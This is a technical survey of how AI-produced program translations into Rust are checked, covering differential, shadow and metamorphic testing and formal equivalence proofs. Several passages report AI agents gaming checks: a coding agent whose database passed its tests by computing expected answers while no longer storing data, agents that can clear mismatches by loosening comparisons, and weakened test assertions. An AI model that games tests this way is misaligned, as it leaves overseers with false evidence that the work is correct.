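The hidden tests are the clearest evidence that the search helps. All three translations were run on the same tests, and ten rounds of search with a weaker model scored higher than a single attempt with a stronger one. Three repeat runs of ACToR averaged 97.0%, so the result was not a lucky run. The gain also appeared with all seven combinations of model and agent software tested.

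The gap between 95.1% and 58.4% is harder to interpret because the two systems were run on different tests. ACToR's discriminator looks for inputs that broke an earlier draft, so its tests are difficult by design. The baseline's tests only had to reach new lines of code. Part of the gap therefore comes from harder tests, but the two percentages alone don't show how much. The gap also depends on the model. With the older Claude Sonnet 4 and an earlier version of ACToR, the scores were 93.9% and 75.0%.

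A comparison on shared tests is more convincing. Li and colleagues ran the baseline's tests on ACToR's 57 translations and on a set by Claude Opus 4.6. Neither system had used these tests. ACToR did better on 32 programs, worse on 3, and tied on 22.

The coverage-based baseline still did worse than ACToR when given a similar budget. ACToR cost about twice as much for the 57 programs, $1,634 against $808, so on the six smaller programs the baseline ran for 25 rounds to match ACToR's cost. Its translations then passed 75 of ACToR's 177 tests, while ACToR's passed 425 of the baseline's 447. At ten rounds, the baseline had the highest line coverage of all the versions but the least correct translations. This fits the byte-packing example, in which a single useless test covers every line.

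Unlike a fixed fuzzer, the discriminator can change the search when it stops producing results. In the logs for ten programs, Li and colleagues counted 127 edits to the fuzzers. In 94 of them, the agent had concluded that the current fuzzer was finding nothing new and switched it to another kind of input. In another 22, it explored variations of a difference it had just found. For `fold`, which wraps long lines of text, the inherited fuzzer and its first revision found no differences, but the second revision found four.

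The 73% and 71% in the table are the pass rates of two versions of the same system, one with the fuzzer and one without, on the tests that the other version had found. After ten rounds, each version still had many defects that a slightly different search could expose, even though the full version passed 98.2% of the handwritten tests. Two programs may therefore still differ even when the discriminator can no longer find a difference between them.

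ACToR handles only single-threaded command-line programs that give the same output every time. The researchers left out 12 of the 69 BSD utilities because each was trivial, needed special privileges or could damage the test environment. ACToR does not translate libraries, whose callers depend on functions and data types that differ between the two languages.

### Replacing one function at a time

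Intel, which takes part in TRACTOR, handles libraries by keeping the C interface until the end. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes a tool that translates one function, data structure or global variable at a time, starting with those that depend on nothing else. For each function, a model writes safe Rust and a thin wrapper that C code can call. The tool replaces the original function with the wrapper and builds a program that is part C and part Rust. If this hybrid passes its tests, the tool moves on to the next piece; otherwise, the model retranslates the current piece from scratch.

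This makes a divergence much easier to trace, because the newest piece is the likely cause. It also lets a team test a half-finished port. The method depends on correct wrappers, so the tool generates each wrapper's signature automatically and rejects any response that changes even one byte of it.

Data structures need a separate test because an early mistake in one affects every function that uses it. IDEAS has the model write code that converts the C structure to Rust and back, with a test that checks the result against the original. In one example, a C block holds eight bytes of text and a pointer to another block, and the contents of both must be unchanged afterward. Arvinte and Cornelius warn that a model could pass such a test with converters that do nothing useful.

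Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all the tests for 73 of 80 TRACTOR projects (150 to 3,000 lines each) without test feedback, and for 75 with it. GPT-5.4 did so for 63 projects without feedback and 70 with it. Pass rates are higher when counted by individual test. Without feedback, Sonnet passed 99% of the tests but failed at least one in seven of the 80 projects.

Experts wrote those tests. To find out whether an agent could write them instead, Arvinte and Cornelius gave Claude Mythos Preview the C code of 68 libraries and asked for tests that would reach every branch through the public functions without triggering undefined behavior. The agent never saw a translation, so it could not copy a translator's mistakes. Its tests reached 88% of branches on average, at a median cost of about $4 per project. When IDEAS used them as feedback instead of the experts' tests, the results were no worse. This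 is better evidence than the coverage figure that an agent can replace the experts. But Sonnet had gained only two projects from test feedback, so a modest difference between the two sets of tests might not have shown up.

In a larger trial, IDEAS translated a program without comparing the old and new versions. The program was a command-line tool built on libgit2, a library for working with Git repositories. IDEAS turned about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of safe Rust, at roughly 55 cents for each of some 4,600 pieces. Arvinte and Cornelius deliberately left out the existing test suite. The Rust compiled, and `git help` worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed at once. One cause was that the Rust code compared two memory addresses when it needed to compare their contents. Both comparisons are legal in safe Rust, so the compiler accepted the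 code. The translator had also left several file-system functions as stubs.

Repairing this took $6.50 of model use and eight hours of a developer's time. Afterward, `git blame` gave exactly the same output as the original on Git's own repository, and the program's benchmark script ran without crashing. That is encouraging for the price, but comparing the output of one command on one repository leaves most of the 116,000 lines unchecked.

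### Thirty million GIFs

Google had far more material for its port of giflib, a C library that reads GIF images. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the project as a way to reduce memory vulnerabilities with AI's help. According to the Taiwanese news report *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026), engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils had Google's Gemini model translate about 3,000 lines of C into Rust. They kept the library's function names so that existing C programs could use the Rust version. People still had to correct some of the code, especially where Rust and C interact.

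The engineers then ran both versions on more than 30 million real GIF files and checked that the decoded images matched bit for bit. If those files were a random sample of what Google's systems receive, and none had influenced the code, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below one file in ten million. But Gemini repaired the translation during this process, so some of the files may have influenced the code. The test is still much closer to real use than Syzygy's million random inputs, because real files contain oddities produced by decades of image software.

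Ordinary files rarely resemble malicious ones, however, so the engineers also fuzzed both versions for six days and 200 million runs. This exposed two faults, both in the original C. In one, the decompression code mishandled an edge case. In the other, which an earlier patch to giflib had introduced, the program wrote past the end of a block of memory. Outside researchers later reported the second fault (CVE-2026-26740), but by then Google's production systems were running the Rust version and were not vulnerable.

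An ordinary fuzzer mainly detects crashes, so it can miss a decoder that produces the wrong image without crashing. A differential fuzzer can detect that the old and new decoders produce different images, but someone then has to decide which is right. If the memory error in the C program causes the difference, it would not count as a fault in the translation, because the inputs that trigger the error cause undefined behavior in C.

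Google's Rust version runs about as fast as the C version, and 何 reports that the company removed the sandbox that used to isolate image decoding, which reduced the longest delays. The 30 million matching images show only that ordinary files decode correctly, so they do not justify removing the sandbox. That decision depends on Rust's memory safety, which depends partly on the unsafe code at the boundary with C, where the engineers had to correct Gemini's work by hand. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) also concludes that such translations still need human oversight.

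## Comparing two versions on live traffic

A team porting a live service can use its real inputs for differential testing. In shadow testing, the old service still answers each user while the new version processes a copy of the request. A harness compares the two results, records any difference and discards the new version's answer. The method is older than AI agents; in 2016 GitHub described Scientist, a library that runs old and new code side by side, always returns the old result and logs mismatches. If the new code crashes, the library catches the error, so the user notices nothing.

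Anthropic used shadow testing when it moved its Messages API from Python to Rust. Customers' programs and Anthropic's own apps reach Claude mainly through this API. According to *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026), the API's traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and fall 2026, and Rust needs much less processor time per request. Claude wrote a first version of the core request path in about a week. Checking it was harder, because users of a live system rely on quirks that no test covers.

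In April, the Rust version passed about 98% of its tests, but only about a quarter of the production inputs that Anthropic compared matched.

### How 98% and 25% can both be right

An operational profile describes how often each input occurs in actual use. John Musa, a reliability engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, popularized the idea in the early 1990s. Write q(x) for the share of requests that consist of input x, and let m(x) be 1 if the two versions agree on x and 0 if they don't. The expected match rate is then

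match rate = the sum of q(x) × m(x) over all inputs x.

The match rate is calculated over all the requests compared, so a common input counts for more than a rare one. The pass rate is calculated over the tests somebody wrote, and each test counts once, even if users rarely do what it checks.

Two defects are enough to produce figures like those from April. Suppose a suite has 1,000 tests and each defect makes a different 10 fail, so the pass rate is 98%. If each defect also affects half of all requests, independently of the other, only 25% of requests (0.5 × 0.5) match. Fixing one defect raises the pass rate by one point but doubles the match rate to 50%. The real port may have had many more defects, and we can't tell how many from either percentage.

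The test pass rate can also be lower than the share of live requests on which the two versions match. A defect in a feature that almost nobody uses might cause 100 of 1,000 tests to fail and still leave 99.9% of requests matching. Tests are better than live traffic at finding such defects because developers deliberately write tests for rare features.

A test in a suite may check only one field of a reply, whereas a shadow test can compare the whole reply, so a single wrong field makes the request a mismatch.

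*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) reports an extreme case of a test suite that did not resemble real use. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster. The database passed its tests but had stopped storing data. The test data followed a pattern, so the program calculated each expected answer instead of looking it up. The computer scientist Ion Stoica and his colleagues call the difference between test conditions and production the "model gap". Real users store unpredictable values, so a shadow test on their requests would have exposed the shortcut almost immediately.

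### One emoji in many requests

A small difference in code can cause a large share of mismatches. Web services usually exchange data as JSON. By default, Python's standard JSON library writes a grinning-face emoji, for example, as `\ud83d\ude00`, which is twelve ordinary characters. Rust's most widely used JSON library writes the emoji itself, which takes four bytes. Comparing the raw bytes therefore produces a mismatch whenever an emoji appears.

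Each request to the Messages API includes the whole conversation so far. If a user types an emoji in the first message, every later request in that conversation contains it. An emoji in an application's standing instructions appears in every request it sends. One line of code may therefore cause thousands of mismatches.

The effect of such a mismatch depends on where it occurs. In a reply to a customer, the customer's program will normally decode both versions to the same emoji. But the API also prepares the model's input. If it inserted a customer's data there as JSON, the model would receive twelve characters of code instead of an emoji and might respond differently. A harness that always treated escaped characters as equal to the originals would miss this difference in the model's input.

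In a shadow test, the old service answers the customer, so a mismatch does not cause a request to fail. Even if the Rust version had been answering, the April figure would not mean that three-quarters of requests failed, because some differences have no effect on the program that receives the reply.

### Running the model once

A language model usually gives different answers when it is sent the same request twice. If each version of the API had called the model separately, nearly every reply would have differed, even with perfect code. Anthropic instead ran the model once per request and replayed its output to the Rust version. Because both versions processed the same output, any difference in their replies came from the code around the model. This also saved the cost of a second run.

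The same technique works for other values that vary between runs. A harness can record the time, a random number or a database result during the first run and supply it to the second. The comparison then doesn't test how the new version obtains that value. For example, a Rust service that timed out too early when the model was slow could still match the old version on every replayed reply.

*Same reply, different turn* (2026), a small experiment that borrows Anthropic's replay idea, found another blind spot. The test used an invented model reply containing a request for a customer's program to look up the weather in Montréal. The experimenter removed the message's end marker and sent the shortened reply twice, changing only the length given in the response header. When the header gave the shortened length, the customer's program accepted the reply and ran the lookup. When it gave the original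 length, the program detected that the connection had closed early, raised an error and never ran the lookup.

The text was identical both times, so a replay that saves only the text and calculates a new length would turn an interrupted response into a complete one. The two versions could match on every such recording but behave differently when a real connection fails. A harness therefore has to record how the response ended as well as what it contained.

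The experiment also produced a harmless difference. The reply arrives as a series of events, and the experimenter moved the event that closes the weather request ahead of the last piece of the request's text. A monitor that checked for the closing event got an empty request, but Anthropic's Python library waited for the whole reply and looked up Montréal as usual. A harness that compared the events one by one would have reported a mismatch that a customer using that version of the library would not have noticed.

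### Side effects

Besides producing a reply, requests often have side effects, such as charging an account, using up part of a customer's hourly limit or saving a file. If both versions of the Messages API had recorded usage, customers would have paid twice, so Anthropic billed each request only once. A harness can still compare what the new version would have charged with the actual charge, without running the new version's code that writes the charge to the database.

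Some side effects also spoil the comparison. Suppose the old service handles a request by deleting a file and reports success. The new version then tries to delete the same file and reports an error because the file is gone, even though its code is correct. Giving the new version its own copy of the data solves this, but the team must keep the two copies in sync. If a legitimate difference in behavior leaves a record in only one copy, later requests that read the record will mismatch too.

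Services that act in the outside world are even harder to compare. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that carries out multi-step office tasks. The team moved its runtime, the software that runs those tasks, from Python to Rust while customers were using it. A full shadow copy of such a system could send every email twice. The harness would have to intercept the second email, compare it with the first, and generate a plausible response so that the copy could continue its task.

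### From a mismatch to an approved fix

At high volume, nobody can examine mismatches one at a time, and the messages behind them belong to customers. Without reading customer content, Anthropic grouped the mismatches by fingerprint, a short label for a kind of difference. A fingerprint can record that a certain field is missing or that a number has become text, without including the field's value. All the emoji mismatches could share one fingerprint, and the team can count how often each fingerprint occurs to decide what to fix first.

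Claude agents then reproduced each mismatch and looked for its cause. If an agent can't see the original message, it has to construct a request that triggers the same difference, and that request can become a permanent test. The agents proposed fixes and engineers approved them. Someone needs to check these fixes because an agent can also remove a mismatch by loosening the comparison, and some test assertions did become weaker in this migration.

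After a fix, Anthropic checked again on fresh traffic. Every minute, a busy service receives inputs the agent hasn't seen, so a fix that handles only the examples the agent studied will soon fail.

The match rate can be a misleading measure of progress. If a request triggers three differences, fixing two still leaves a mismatch. A team may therefore fix many defects with little change in the match rate, then see it jump after one more fix. The number of distinct unexplained fingerprints is probably a better measure of the remaining work.

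Anthropic announced on November 25 that it had completed the migration. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that the migration cut processor use per request by about 70%, so the same processors could serve roughly 3.3 times as many requests. It also reports that testing and human review took months. The April comparison suggests that this time was necessary, because releasing the Rust version on the strength of its 98% pass rate would have changed something about most of the requests compared, though many of the changes may have been harmless.

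### What traffic leaves out

Live traffic is a much better sample of real use than a test suite, so the 3/n bound fits it better. But requests, like the assertions in a single test, are not independent. One customer's program may send nearly the same request 100,000 times.

Rare inputs are also likely to be missing, as in any random sample. Some inputs follow a calendar, so a two-week shadow test in the middle of a month will miss a report that customers request on the first. The operational profile also changes, since a new app can suddenly make a rare feature common. By then the team may have shut down the old service and lost its oracle.

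Hostile inputs are scarce for a different reason. Attackers send requests to public services, but during a shadow test they see only the old version's responses, so they can't learn which inputs break the new version until it starts serving responses. A defect like Bun's crash on a five-byte UTF-16 file could go undetected until then, even after months of ordinary uploads.

A shadow test also doesn't show how users would react to the new version, because each customer's next request follows from the old version's reply. In *Same reply, different turn*, a faulty test program swapped the forecasts for Montréal and Québec, and the experimenter found the mistake by examining the next request. If the new version of a service caused a similar mix-up in a customer's program, the request revealing it would never arrive during a shadow test, so the harness would have to detect the cause in the new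 version's reply.

### Switching over gradually

Some teams instead let the new version answer part of the traffic. LiteLLM makes a gateway that passes requests from applications to different companies' models. According to LiteLLM's *rust gateway*, customers can turn on the gateway's Rust core for one model at a time, and the gateway falls back to the Python code on any error. Each response from the Rust core carries a label, which makes faults easier to trace.

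A fallback protects users from crashes but not from wrong answers that raise no error, such as those from FLOURINE's byte-packing function. A shadow test can catch these wrong answers before they reach users.

GitHub also replaced its old code gradually when it ported the Copilot runtime, the software that runs its coding agent, from TypeScript to Rust. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that the result was 800,000 lines and that a rewrite of that size would have been unaffordable before agents. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (proposed sets of changes). The N-API interface let the remaining TypeScript code and the new Rust code call each other, so GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout.

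GitHub relied on automated tests and human review. If the pull requests contained all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, which is a lot for a person to compare closely with the original. Releasing the port in stages makes faults easier to locate, because the most recently replaced part is the first place to look when something breaks. But without a side-by-side comparison, users may still be the first to encounter a difference that the tests missed.

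Many programs have no live traffic to copy. A command-line tool runs on its users' machines, and a library runs inside other people's programs, so their developers may never see the inputs. They can collect realistic files instead, as Google did with 30 million GIFs. A controller for a machine that is still being designed has no past inputs, so its engineers have to generate test inputs.

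## Metamorphic testing: checking relations between runs

Unlike differential testing and shadow testing, metamorphic testing does not need a source program that still runs. The tester runs the translation several times on related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be.

Segura, Sánchez and colleagues use the sine function as an example in their 2016 survey of the method. For any x, sin(x) = sin(π − x). A tester who does not know the sine of 12 can still have the program compute sin(12) and sin(π − 12). If the results differ by more than a rounding error, the program is wrong.

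In general, let f be the program, R a relation between inputs and R′ a relation between outputs. Together they form a metamorphic relation if every correct program satisfies this rule:

if R(x, x′) holds, then R′(f(x), f(x′)) holds.

For the sine function, R is x′ = π − x and R′ is equality. A metamorphic test compares one program's results on two or more inputs, and a later input may also depend on an earlier output. Differential testing instead compares two programs on one input, S(x) with T(x).

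Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), partly for programs whose answers are hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a network of two-way roads. Confirming that a route is the shortest means solving the problem again, but a tester can compare the results of several runs. The distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, and if the route passes through C, the distances from A to C and from C to B must add up to the total.

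Metamorphic testing is also meant to get more information from tests that pass. In another example, a program looks up numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving it, but skips one number whenever it moves to the upper half. It correctly finds 25 in position 6. Searches for its neighbors, 18 and 40, should then return positions 5 and 7, but the program reports both numbers as missing.

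### Relations for a translated program

Suppose an agent translates a C function that sorts a list of numbers. Shuffling the input should not change the output. Adding a copy of one number should make the output one item longer. Adding a number smaller than all the others to the end of the input should put that number at the front of the output and leave the rest unchanged. The table shows the results of applying these relations to five faulty translations, using only small numbers as test data.

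| Faulty translation | Shuffle | Add a copy | Add a new smallest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the list unsorted | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Drops repeated numbers | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Sorts from largest to smallest | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Always returns an empty list | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Keeps only 32 bits of each 64-bit number | Missed | Missed | Missed |

It would be easy to drop repeated numbers by mistake in Rust, because its standard ordered set keeps its contents sorted but stores each value only once.

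Shuffling misses four of the five because it tests only whether every ordering of a list gives the same output, and an empty list meets that condition. All metamorphic relations share this weakness. In a later review, also called *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) describe them as "necessary properties", meaning that every correct program has them, but an incorrect one may too. *GenMorph* (2023) adds that a single relation usually applies to only some inputs, so it will almost inevitably miss some faults.

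Relations are more powerful when combined with a trusted answer. If the original test suite records the correct output for one list of ten different numbers, the shuffle relation extends that answer to all 3,628,800 orderings of the list. A team can therefore derive many more tests from an old suite without running the source program. But these tests all use the same ten numbers, so if the numbers are small, none would expose the 32-bit error.

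A violation doesn't always mean the program is faulty. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) points out that the relation may not apply to the test data. If the function sorts customer records by surname, shuffling the input can legitimately change the order of two people called Smith. In a port, the source program may also violate the relation, and then a faithful translation will too. If the source program still runs, it makes sense to try each relation on it first.

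### A round trip through a recovery tool

Compressing a file and then decompressing it should return the original file. This relation holds for any file and can be checked without recorded outputs. It would have been a better check on Syzygy's translation of Zopfli than comparing compression ratios.

A round trip can still succeed if both halves share a mistake. If the translated compressor and decompressor both copy their input, every file comes back unchanged. The same is true if the compressor scrambles its output and the decompressor unscrambles it, although neither program could then exchange files with the old version. To detect such mistakes, a tester can have the old decompressor read the new compressor's files and the new decompressor read the old compressor's files.

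Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RustMap*, used GPT-4o to translate bzip2, which has more than 7,000 lines of code. They report that the translation can compress and decompress the given test files, which no existing tool's translation could do. They acknowledge that they used only a few test cases for each program.

Hassnain found that the released check decompresses the translation's files with the C version of bzip2, which is a good way to test whether the two versions are compatible. But the check first passes each file through bzip2recover, which Seward (2005), in *bzip2recover.c*, describes as a program to salvage data from damaged files. The program searches for the marker at the start of each compressed block and copies each block into a new file with a proper header.

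Write C for the translated compressor, D for the ordinary decompressor and r for the recovery step. The relation that users depend on is

D(C(x)) = x,

but the check tested

D(r(C(x))) = x.

The translation begins every file with 5,000 stray zero bytes. The check passed because the recovery tool discards them. Without the recovery step, bzip2 rejects even the files made from RustMap's own test data, so someone who used the translation for backups could not open those backups with the standard command.

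The recovery step weakens the relation because r turns many different files, intact or damaged, into the same result, so the comparison does not detect any difference that r removes. The choice of test files also mattered. A photograph would have failed the check even with the recovery step, because the translation turns some of its bytes into FF.

### Equivalence modulo inputs

Metamorphic relations can test a translator as well as an individual translation. The input x is then a source program, and the output f(x) is its translation. If two source programs behave the same, their translations should behave the same as each other.

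Compiler researchers have used metamorphic testing for years, but they need to choose the program rewrites carefully. *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code* (Regehr, 2014) explains that replacing x with x + 0 is a poor test because the compiler's optimizer immediately undoes it.

Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014), found a better kind of rewrite. They run a program P on a set of inputs I, record which lines run, and delete some of those that don't. The resulting program Q may behave differently from P on other inputs, but

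Q(i) = P(i) for every i in I.

Le and colleagues call this equivalence modulo inputs. They compile both programs and run them on I. If the results differ, the compiler has a bug, provided P is deterministic and has no undefined behavior.

One of their test programs contains a function with ten checks that each stop the program if a value is wrong. All the values were right, so their tool could safely delete five of the stop commands. This made the function so short that the Clang compiler copied it into the code that called it, where two optimizations conflicted. According to the compiler's developers, one optimization probably replaced operations on three separate bytes with a single four-byte read. The other treated that read as undefined behavior because it went past the end of the data, and left out the instructions that set the bytes. The original program had compiled correctly only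 because its function was too long to copy.

In eleven months, Le and colleagues reported 147 developer-confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM. Most made the compiler produce wrong code rather than crash. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, notes that almost all the bugs came from variants of Csmith's random programs. He asks whether Csmith alone would have found as many in the same computing time.

### Rewriting code for a language model

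A language model has no optimizer to remove trivial changes before it translates, so even an unused variable may affect the result. *Kaizen* (Ludwig, Anklesaria et al., 2026) tested this by having models translate scientific programs from CUDA, which is specific to Nvidia's graphics processors, into OpenMP, which runs on many kinds of hardware. Before translation, Kaizen changes the programs in ways such as renaming variables, adding misleading comments and inserting code that never runs.

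Kaizen added two unused variables to a simulation of nerve cells. The model's translation omitted them, but it also omitted the next line, which counts down the time until a cell can fire again. The researchers tried three of the developers' test inputs, and the translation gave the right results on all of them. Kaizen's fuzzer exposed the error with other inputs, including one that simulates a single time step.

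The extra variables may not have caused the mistake. The same model translated 393 versions of this program, and none of the translations matched the CUDA program on every generated input. The CUDA program also failed its own checks on some of these inputs, which makes the result harder to interpret. A program that interpolates map data gives clearer evidence. The model translated only 43 of its 92 equivalent versions correctly, though another model got all 92 right. Some of this variation could be due to chance. The models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, were also far weaker than those that now port whole programs.

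If the source program can't run, a tester can compare the translations of equivalent versions. If two translations produce different outputs, at least one is wrong. Matching outputs are weaker evidence because a model can repeat its mistakes. If it had dropped the same line from all 393 versions, the translations' outputs would still have matched.

This test also depends on the rewrites preserving the program's meaning. Ludwig and colleagues check each rewritten program by compiling it and running it on the developers' inputs, which can miss changes in meaning. One of their rewrites changes the order of conditions. C code often checks that a pointer is not null before using it in the next condition, and reversing the two can crash the program. Tests that never supply a null pointer would not detect the change.

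### Perturbing automotive code

Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, studied such rewrites, which they call code perturbations, in C-to-Rust translation. They used 50 small C files. Thirty contained unpublished automotive code, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training, and the other 20 came from audio libraries and programming contests.

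Weiss and colleagues' system sends errors from the Rust compiler and a style checker back to the model. Once the code passes both, a differential fuzzer compares it with the original C code for a fixed time, and the model receives any input on which the two differ. Each run allows up to five attempts. A translation counts as successful if the fuzzer finds no difference, so the same kind of check is used for both repair and evaluation. They call passing this check a strong indication of equivalence, not a proof.

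They report pass@5, the estimated chance that at least one of five separate runs succeeds, averaged over the files. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on unchanged code:

| Attempts allowed per run | Compiles | Passes the fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% |
| 2 | 98% | 78% |
| 3 | 98% | 78% |
| 4 | 100% | 78% |
| 5 | 100% | 79% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the first round of feedback. Feedback also narrowed the gap between models. On a single run without feedback, GPT-4o mini's success rate was about 50% higher than that of Phi-4, a small open model, but with feedback the gap was 13%. The newer GPT-5 mini started from a higher success rate and also gained substantially from the first round. Some of the remaining failures came from the test setup, since the fuzzing nearly always failed for two of the 50 files.

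The 51 perturbations ranged from typos in comments to rewritten logical conditions. Some replaced variable names with single letters or changed `for` loops to `while` loops. Most had little effect on GPT-4o mini's success rate. The exception was using a language model to move blocks of code into new functions, which lowered the rate noticeably. Weiss and colleagues suspect that this change complicates the control flow. Some perturbations also made it harder to connect the code to the fuzzer, so some failures may not have been translation errors.

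The average can stay stable even when translations of the same program disagree. Weiss and colleagues compared each translation with C code, not with the other translations. They also drew random sets of 20 runs with different perturbations and scored each file by its worst, average and best result. The average was about the same as for unchanged code, but the worst and best results were far apart. At least part of that gap would probably appear without perturbations, since the model's settings allowed its answers to vary.

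Choosing the best result for each file raised pass@5 by up to 9% compared with unchanged code. Perturbations can therefore help a translator by giving it more varied candidates to choose from. But some of that gain may come from defective translations that the fuzzer missed, which is a risk whenever tests are used to select candidates.

Renaming variables and swapping loops also miss many differences that cause trouble in ports, such as how C and Rust parse numbers. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review of 45 papers, recommends designing relations for particular tasks, and for translation it suggests rewriting library calls.

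### When relations are the best evidence

Differential testing is usually stronger than metamorphic testing when the source program can be run and allows only one result for each input. With almost any list, it would expose a function that sorts backward, which the shuffle relation would never catch.

Relations are more useful once the source program can no longer run, perhaps because its hardware is gone or the team has shut down the old service. Chen and colleagues proposed using relations on systems already in production, where nobody normally checks the outputs. They warned that the extra runs must not change the production database.

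Relations also help when several answers are correct. If two routes are equally short, the C program may return one and the Rust program the other. A direct comparison reports a mismatch, but each program must still find the same shortest distance in both directions. For a program that uses random numbers, a tester can check relations between averages over many runs. In a simulation of a checkout line, for example, the average wait should not fall when customers arrive more often.

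In scientific computing, there may be no trusted answer to compare against, because only the source program has ever computed the result and it may be wrong. Testers can then derive a relation from the mathematics. For example, Chen and colleagues describe a program that solves a set of linear equations, where swapping two equations must leave the solution unchanged. If only the translation violates this relation, it has probably introduced a bug. If both programs violate it, the bug is probably an old one, and someone has to decide whether the translation should keep it.

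## Proving that one translation preserves behavior

A proof can cover every input, while tests, fuzzers and live traffic give evidence only about the inputs that were run.

Translation validation means proving that one particular translation preserves the behavior of its source program. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed it for compilers in *Translation Validation* in 1998. After each run of the compiler, a separate validator tries to prove that the output correctly implements the source program. The validator needs a common mathematical description of both languages and a definition of correct implementation, which the paper takes to be refinement. In 2000 George Necula applied the idea to GCC, validating its output for programs as large as GCC itself and the Linux kernel.

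The alternative is to verify the translator. Leroy's CompCert has a machine-checked proof that covers every C program it can compile, so nobody has to validate its output one program at a time. Blazy (2023) motivates such work in lectures on verified compilers by citing the Csmith study, which reported 25 bugs that GCC's developers considered serious enough to block a release. The study found wrong-code bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert but none in the verified part.

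CompCert's proof is possible because a compiler applies fixed rules, and people can reason about each one. A language model has no such rules. Its output depends on billions of learned numbers, and it may translate the same function differently on two occasions. A theorem that all its translations are correct would be false anyway, so the proof has to come after each translation. An advantage is that the proof doesn't depend on how the translator works or whether it is reliable. Heimdall, which Dasu and colleagues built for programs inside the Linux kernel, treats the language model as untrusted and relies on its equivalence checker to reject mistranslations.

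### Running a program on symbols

Symbolic execution runs a program with symbols in place of actual values. When the program reaches a decision that depends on a symbol, the tool follows both branches and records the condition for each. Every path ends with a condition on the inputs and a formula for each output.

A short function in the CSV library libcsv sets the size of the blocks in which a parser requests memory. Bai and Palit found a mistake in GPT-4o's translation of it. Call the old size b and the requested size s. If the parser exists, the C function always stores s, but the Rust function first checks whether b is zero:

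| Condition | New size in C | New size in Rust |
|---|---|---|
| b is not 0 | s | s |
| b is 0 | s | 0 |

The model had apparently turned a check that the parser exists into a check that its old block size is not zero. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, can look for values of b and s that make the results differ. It would return an exposing input, something like b = 0 and s = 128. A test that changed one ordinary size to another would have passed. If the solver proved that no such values exist, the two functions would agree on every input that the paths cover.

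Loops make this much harder. If a loop branches two ways at each character of a 100-character text, there can be 2^100 paths. Tools therefore limit the running time, the length of the data or the number of paths. They also replace some function calls with stubs, which return an arbitrary symbol instead of running the function.

### Comparing formulas as graphs

Bai and Palit's tool, RustAssure, compiles each C function and its Rust translation to LLVM IR and runs both in KLEE, a symbolic execution engine. It replaces the functions they call with stubs, so it can check one function even if the rest of the translation doesn't compile. It then represents the formula for each output as a graph and counts the edits needed to turn the C graph into the Rust one, treating zero edits as a match.

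Bai and Palit chose this comparison because it was simpler to build than one that uses a solver. It can raise false alarms, since x + x and 2x are always equal but have different graphs. It could also miss real differences, because Rust adds many steps that widen an integer to a larger type, and RustAssure removes those it classifies as redundant. The position of such a step can affect the result. For example, FLOURINE's byte-packing function was wrong because it widened each byte after the shift instead of before it.

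The evaluation used five C projects with 176 functions. GPT-4o's translations compiled for 158 of them, and the abstract reports that 72% of these gave equivalent results. That figure is the share of output values that matched (237 of 328), not of functions, so a function that returns the right number but writes the wrong data elsewhere can still contribute a match.

RustAssure did find errors that are easy to overlook. In C, one case of a `switch` statement runs on into the next unless the programmer stops it, whereas Rust's `match` runs only one case. Two models' translations of the function that finishes reading a CSV file did not account for this difference. Across four models, the tool found errors of this kind in 20 functions, not counting trivial failures such as empty functions. When Bai and Palit reviewed two of the libraries by hand, they found no bugs that the tool had missed,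 and 12% to 14% of its alarms were false.

These results don't prove equivalence for all inputs. Symbolic execution had a three-hour time limit and ran between 72% and 96% of the Rust instructions, depending on the project and model, so a match applies only to the paths that KLEE explored. Hassnain also points out that RustAssure replaces calls through function pointers with stubs, so it cannot observe callbacks, which libcsv uses to deliver each field it reads. The check therefore could not have detected that GPT-4o's version confuses empty fields with quoted empty ones. RustAssure recorded no verdict for that function.

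### Bounded model checking and the hexagonal numbers

Bounded model checking also uses symbols, but it combines the paths into one large formula. To make the formula finite, the tool replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, and this number is the bound.

*VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) describes a translator that uses Kani, a model checker for Rust. Since Kani works only on Rust, VERT needs a trustworthy Rust copy of the source program to compare with the language model's translation. It compiles the C program to WebAssembly, a low-level format that many languages can be compiled to, and a rule-based tool called rWasm converts the result to Rust. This copy is almost unreadable, and VERT discards it after the comparison.

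VERT then applies three checks. It first runs both versions on random inputs. If the versions agree, it gives Kani 120 seconds to look for differences within a loop bound. Finally, it raises the bound and turns on unwind checks, which assert that no loop can run past the bound. Yang and colleagues call this last stage full verification because a pass covers every input the harness can generate.

Claude 2 translated about 1,400 short programs from C, C++ and Go, and 42% of the translations passed bounded verification. Only 43 translations passed full verification, 15 of them from C. Even in full verification, the harness generates lists no longer than the one in a sample call. Users can restrict text to ASCII to avoid false alarms, but this excludes the non-ASCII bytes that C and Rust programs often handle differently.

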